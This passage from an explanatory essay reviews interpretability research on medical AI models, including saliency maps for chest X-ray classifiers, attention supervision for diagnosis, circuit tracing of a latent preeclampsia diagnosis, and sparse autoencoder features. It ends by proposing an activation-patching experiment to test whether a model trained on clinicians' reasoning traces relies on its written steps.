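A₁ is the first channel's grid and α₁ is its weight. If two channels have weights of 2 and −1, and values of 0.8 and 0.5 at one spot in the hip patient's lung, the map's value there is 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.1.

They made maps for 300 X-rays and correlated them with the places that human readers had marked. A correlation of 1 means two maps rise and fall together, 0 means no linear relation, and −1 means they are opposites. Averaged over ten findings, the correlation was 0.083 for the copy trained on traces alone and −0.004 for the copy that also learned from the coordinates, although the second copy was more accurate. Even a correlation of 0.083 means one map accounts for only about 0.7% of the variation in the other, so neither copy's maps bore much resemblance to the readers' marks.

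Sharma and colleagues conclude that the coordinates changed the model's behaviour without making it search like a person. They may be right, because most of the extra accuracy came from fewer false alarms on normal X-rays, and a model could learn to report abnormalities less readily without learning where to look.

The results for individual findings fit this conclusion less well. The map correlation rose for atelectasis (partly collapsed lung), and on X-rays from the two outside hospitals the detection rate for atelectasis rose from 38% to about 73%. The correlation fell for oedema, pneumonia, an enlarged heart and pneumothorax, and their detection rates fell or barely changed. This is only weak evidence that human-like maps and better detection may occur together, because each rate comes from only about 50 images and the maps come from different X-rays.

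The other explanation is that the maps measure the model's processing poorly. One reason to suspect this is that nobody knows what a good score would be. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) found a similarity of 0.632 between one radiologist's gaze and that of the others. Correcting for everyone's tendency to look at the middle of the image reduced it to 0.028. Sharma and colleagues call their measure a "residual" correlation but do not define it. If it includes a similar correction, even two radiologists might score close to zero. They could check by correlating two readers' marks in the same way.

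### Checks on saliency methods

A basic check of a saliency method is to replace the model's learned parameters with random ones. The saliency map should change completely, because nothing the model learned remains. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) recounts that some saliency methods fail this test, and that several others did little better than chance at identifying the parts of an image that mattered. Grad-CAM does comparatively well. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*, found that it was the method most sensitive to randomisation on pneumonia X-rays.

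Passing this check shows only that the map depends on what the model learned. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tested Grad-CAM on two X-ray classifiers that both passed. The brightest point of the map fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined for 57.5% of findings with a convolutional network and 38.1% with a transformer. Radiologists asked to mark the same findings hit the area 88.8% of the time. The maps also barely helped catch the classifiers' mistakes. Adding a measure of how much the map concentrated on the chest to a detector based on the model's own confidence raised the detector's area under the curve by at most 0.011.

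Grad-CAM was particularly unreliable on the transformer, where it agreed poorly with two other methods that agreed with each other. CheXthought's copies are based on Qwen3-VL, which is also a transformer.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested a close relative of that model. They covered each small patch of an X-ray in turn and recorded how much the answer shifted, which gave a map of each patch's influence. They compared this map with the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes at a given step. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, the two maps had a correlation of −0.117. About 20% of its attention fell inside the box that a radiologist had drawn around the finding, but only 3% of the measured influence did. For MedGemma, 9% of the attention and 15% of the influence fell inside the box. An attention map would therefore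 overstate how much Qwen relied on the marked region and understate how much MedGemma did.

Sadanandan and Behzadan did not apply Grad-CAM to Qwen, so their result doesn't directly discredit CheXthought's maps, but it does make poor measurement the more likely explanation. The masking test also supports that explanation. Both of CheXthought's trained copies usually stopped reporting a finding once black pixels covered it, which would be surprising if they had been relying on other parts of the image. Patch-by-patch maps of the two copies would better test whether the coordinates changed which regions they use.

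### Training attention towards clinical evidence

Attention can also be a training target. Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Trustworthy Clinical Diagnosis Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, developed a method called etiology-aware attention supervision for three easily confused emergencies: appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) and pancreatitis. It has three stages:

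1. They listed the relevant examination findings, blood tests and scan results from clinical guidelines. A language model marked these in patients' records, and people corrected the marks.
2. They looked for attention heads, the units that each compute one set of attention weights, whose strongest weight most often fell on the marked evidence. For the model Qwen2.5-7B, they chose four.
3. They fine-tuned the model with an extra penalty whenever those heads attended to anything else.

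In simplified form, the loss is:

loss = ordinary loss + (λ / 2) × (1 + cos(πe / E)) × (1 − share of attention on the evidence)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, e is the current training step and E is the total number of steps. If the chosen heads put 30% of their attention on the evidence, the penalty is 0.7λ at the start of training, 0.35λ halfway through and zero at the end.

Li and colleagues report that the method raised average accuracy by 15.65% over the original models. Most of that did not come from the attention penalty, as their own comparison shows:

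| Training | Qwen, accuracy | DeepSeek-distill, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.4% | 90.9% |
| Marked evidence, no attention penalty | 94.2% | 90.2% |
| Neither | 91.6% | 82.2% |
| Penalty on heads chosen only by layer | 73.9% | 74.2% |

The penalty added about one percentage point for each model. It mainly moved errors from one disease to another. In Qwen, it raised detection of pancreatitis from 84% to 97% but lowered detection of cholecystitis from 94% to 90%. In DeepSeek-distill, detection rose 15 points for pancreatitis and fell 10 points for cholecystitis.

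The method looks more useful on 263 harder cases from a Chinese hospital, in which the patient's first diagnosis had differed from the final one. Qwen's accuracy was 70.4% before training, 67.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 76.6% after the full method. But this test did not include a version without the penalty, so the gain could come from the marked evidence rather than the penalty.

After training, the models attended more to the marked evidence. This is not strong evidence that they used it, because the penalty rewarded attention directly. An attention weight sets how much of a token's information a head passes on, but that information may be slight, and later layers may not use it. Qwen also has hundreds of other heads that the penalty did not apply to. Li and colleagues say that their method of choosing heads does not establish a causal role. A direct test would block the chosen heads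 from attending to a patient's lipase result (a blood test for pancreatitis) and check whether pancreatitis became less likely. The poor results in the table's last row show that interfering with attention can damage a model, but not that the diagnosis depends on the four selected heads.

### A candidate diagnosis that the model had not written

The clearest published look at a diagnosis inside a language model is another of Anthropic's 2025 examples. It relies on features, which are patterns of activation that researchers can associate with a recognisable concept. *Circuit Tracing* describes the method, in which researchers replace parts of the model with a more interpretable component trained to imitate them, then graph how that component's features influence one another and the output.

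The prompt described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98 and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. It asked for the one other symptom worth asking about. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "visual disturbances". The graph shows this sequence:

1. Features for pregnancy, high blood pressure and the other findings became active.
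2. Together they activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. The prompt did not contain the word.
3. Features for a rival explanation, disease of the gallbladder and bile ducts, also became active, as they should in a differential diagnosis.
4. The preeclampsia features activated features for its other signs, including disturbed vision and protein in the urine. These were the model's two most likely answers.

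After reading the model's features, the researchers intervened by suppressing the ones for preeclampsia. The features for the associated signs switched off, and the most likely answer became a question about decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease. This is more convincing than a garbled answer would have been, because the model moved to the follow-up question for its other candidate diagnosis.

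The model named preeclampsia only afterwards, when it justified its question. Its answer therefore depended on an internal step that used the diagnosis, and not on the explanation it wrote later.

The example is a proof of concept. The researchers published graphs for only four medical prompts, all with textbook symptoms, and describe each graph as a partial account. Some of the other three are less clear. For a man with probable heart failure, the model suggested asking about chest pain, which would help distinguish heart failure from a blocked coronary artery, but the researchers could not tell whether it had weighed the two possibilities. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also a general-purpose model, and there is no indication that its developers trained it on clinicians' traces.

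### Features in medical models

Work in 2026 has extended these methods to medical models. Much of it uses sparse autoencoders, which represent a model's activations using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In *PSF-Med* (2026), each token activates about 77 of roughly 16,000 features in one layer of MedGemma.

In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) studied 11 open models, three of them medical. They sorted 8,617 hospital discharge notes into 17 broad disease groups and found the direction in the models' activations that distinguished each group. Then they pushed the activations in that direction while the model classified new notes. In II-Medical-8B, a medical version of Qwen, this raised the probability of the correct group from 0.111 to 0.189, while random pushes of the same size had much less effect. In the small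 version of MedGemma, the effect was tiny and no larger than that of random pushes.

Their results also show that a signal can be easy to read without having much effect on the model's answers. The disease group was almost equally readable at every depth of the network, but in one Qwen model, pushing that signal changed the answers by 0.283 at the most effective depths and by only 0.022 at others. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) gives a similar example from general text. Removing the feature most strongly associated with an answer barely changed the answer's probability, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

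Hospital coding puts embolism under diseases of the circulation and pneumonia under diseases of the lungs, so the groups separate these two diagnoses for the hip patient. Pushing either direction might change her leading diagnosis. But "disease of the circulation" is much broader than "a clot in the leg could have reached the lung". To test whether the model carries out that step, researchers would need a signal for the step itself.

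Finding a feature that represents a reasoning step will be difficult. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) found that inserting a few associated words into unrelated text activated 45% to 90% of the features that seemed to represent reasoning. A feature labelled "weighing the alternatives" may respond only to the word "however". Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, trained autoencoders repeatedly on a small model of health records, and only 21% of the features reappeared from one run to another.

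*Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (2026) comes closest to studying a trace-trained model. It adjusts internal features in models that write X-ray reports. The method selects each feature according to the type of clinical error that adjusting it affects, and it also works on CheXOne, a medical model trained with GRPO. This shows that the tools can work on such models, but not that a diagnosis depends on the written steps. None of these studies compares a model trained on clinicians' traces with a label-only control.

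### An experiment on the hip patient

The most suitable method is activation swapping, usually called activation patching. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs both prompts, then reruns the second with one activation replaced by the matching activation from the first. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried the relevant information.

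For the hip patient, the researcher would need a copy of a model trained on clinicians' traces and its label-only control. The experiment could go as follows:

1. Give each copy her original case and a version in which both calves are normal. Under the Wells rule, the next test should change from a CT scan to a D-dimer. If a copy does not make that change, it has no correct response to explain.
2. Supply both copies with the same written steps in both versions, and make step 4 neutral: "Next, consider what her calves suggest." The words then reveal nothing about the calves, but the activations at that point may.
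3. Run the original case again, replacing the activations at step 4 with those from the normal-calf version. Leave her case description and every written word unchanged.
4. Repeat the swap at the sentence about her calves in the case description instead.

The score could be the logarithm of the odds of CT over D-dimer. Suppose it is 2.0 for the original patient, −1.0 with normal calves and 0.5 after the swap at step 4:

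share of the effect = (2.0 − 0.5) / (2.0 − (−1.0)) = 50%

Half of the calf's influence on the recommendation would then pass through the model's processing at step 4. *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar scale to find where models store knowledge about classes of drugs. The possible results would mean different things:

| Effect of the swap at step 4 | Interpretation |
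|---|---|
| Large in the trace-trained copy, small in the label-only copy | Training on traces made the recommendation depend more on this step |
| Large in both | The model uses such a step when it is given one, with or without training on traces |
| Small in both, but large when the swap is in the case description | The recommendation mostly bypasses the step |
| Small in both places | Inconclusive, because the information may take several routes |

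The researcher would have to try many layers and positions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) took activations from models' written reasoning on general tasks and inserted them into runs where the model answered immediately. Only 17% of the inserted activations in one model and 28% in another produced the right answer.

Controls matter here as much as in training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a swap can create a combination of activations the model would never produce by itself, so the answer may change simply because the swap disrupts the model. Swapping in activations from an unrelated patient would show how much disruption alone can change the answer. A third copy, trained on synthetic traces, would show whether it matters that clinicians wrote the steps. The researcher would also need to test many patients,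 since a result for one could reflect a quirk of her wording.

CheXthought's traces would not suit this patient because a chest X-ray does not show her calf. MedCaseReasoning's case reports would suit her better, and about 13,600 of them are available for training both copies.
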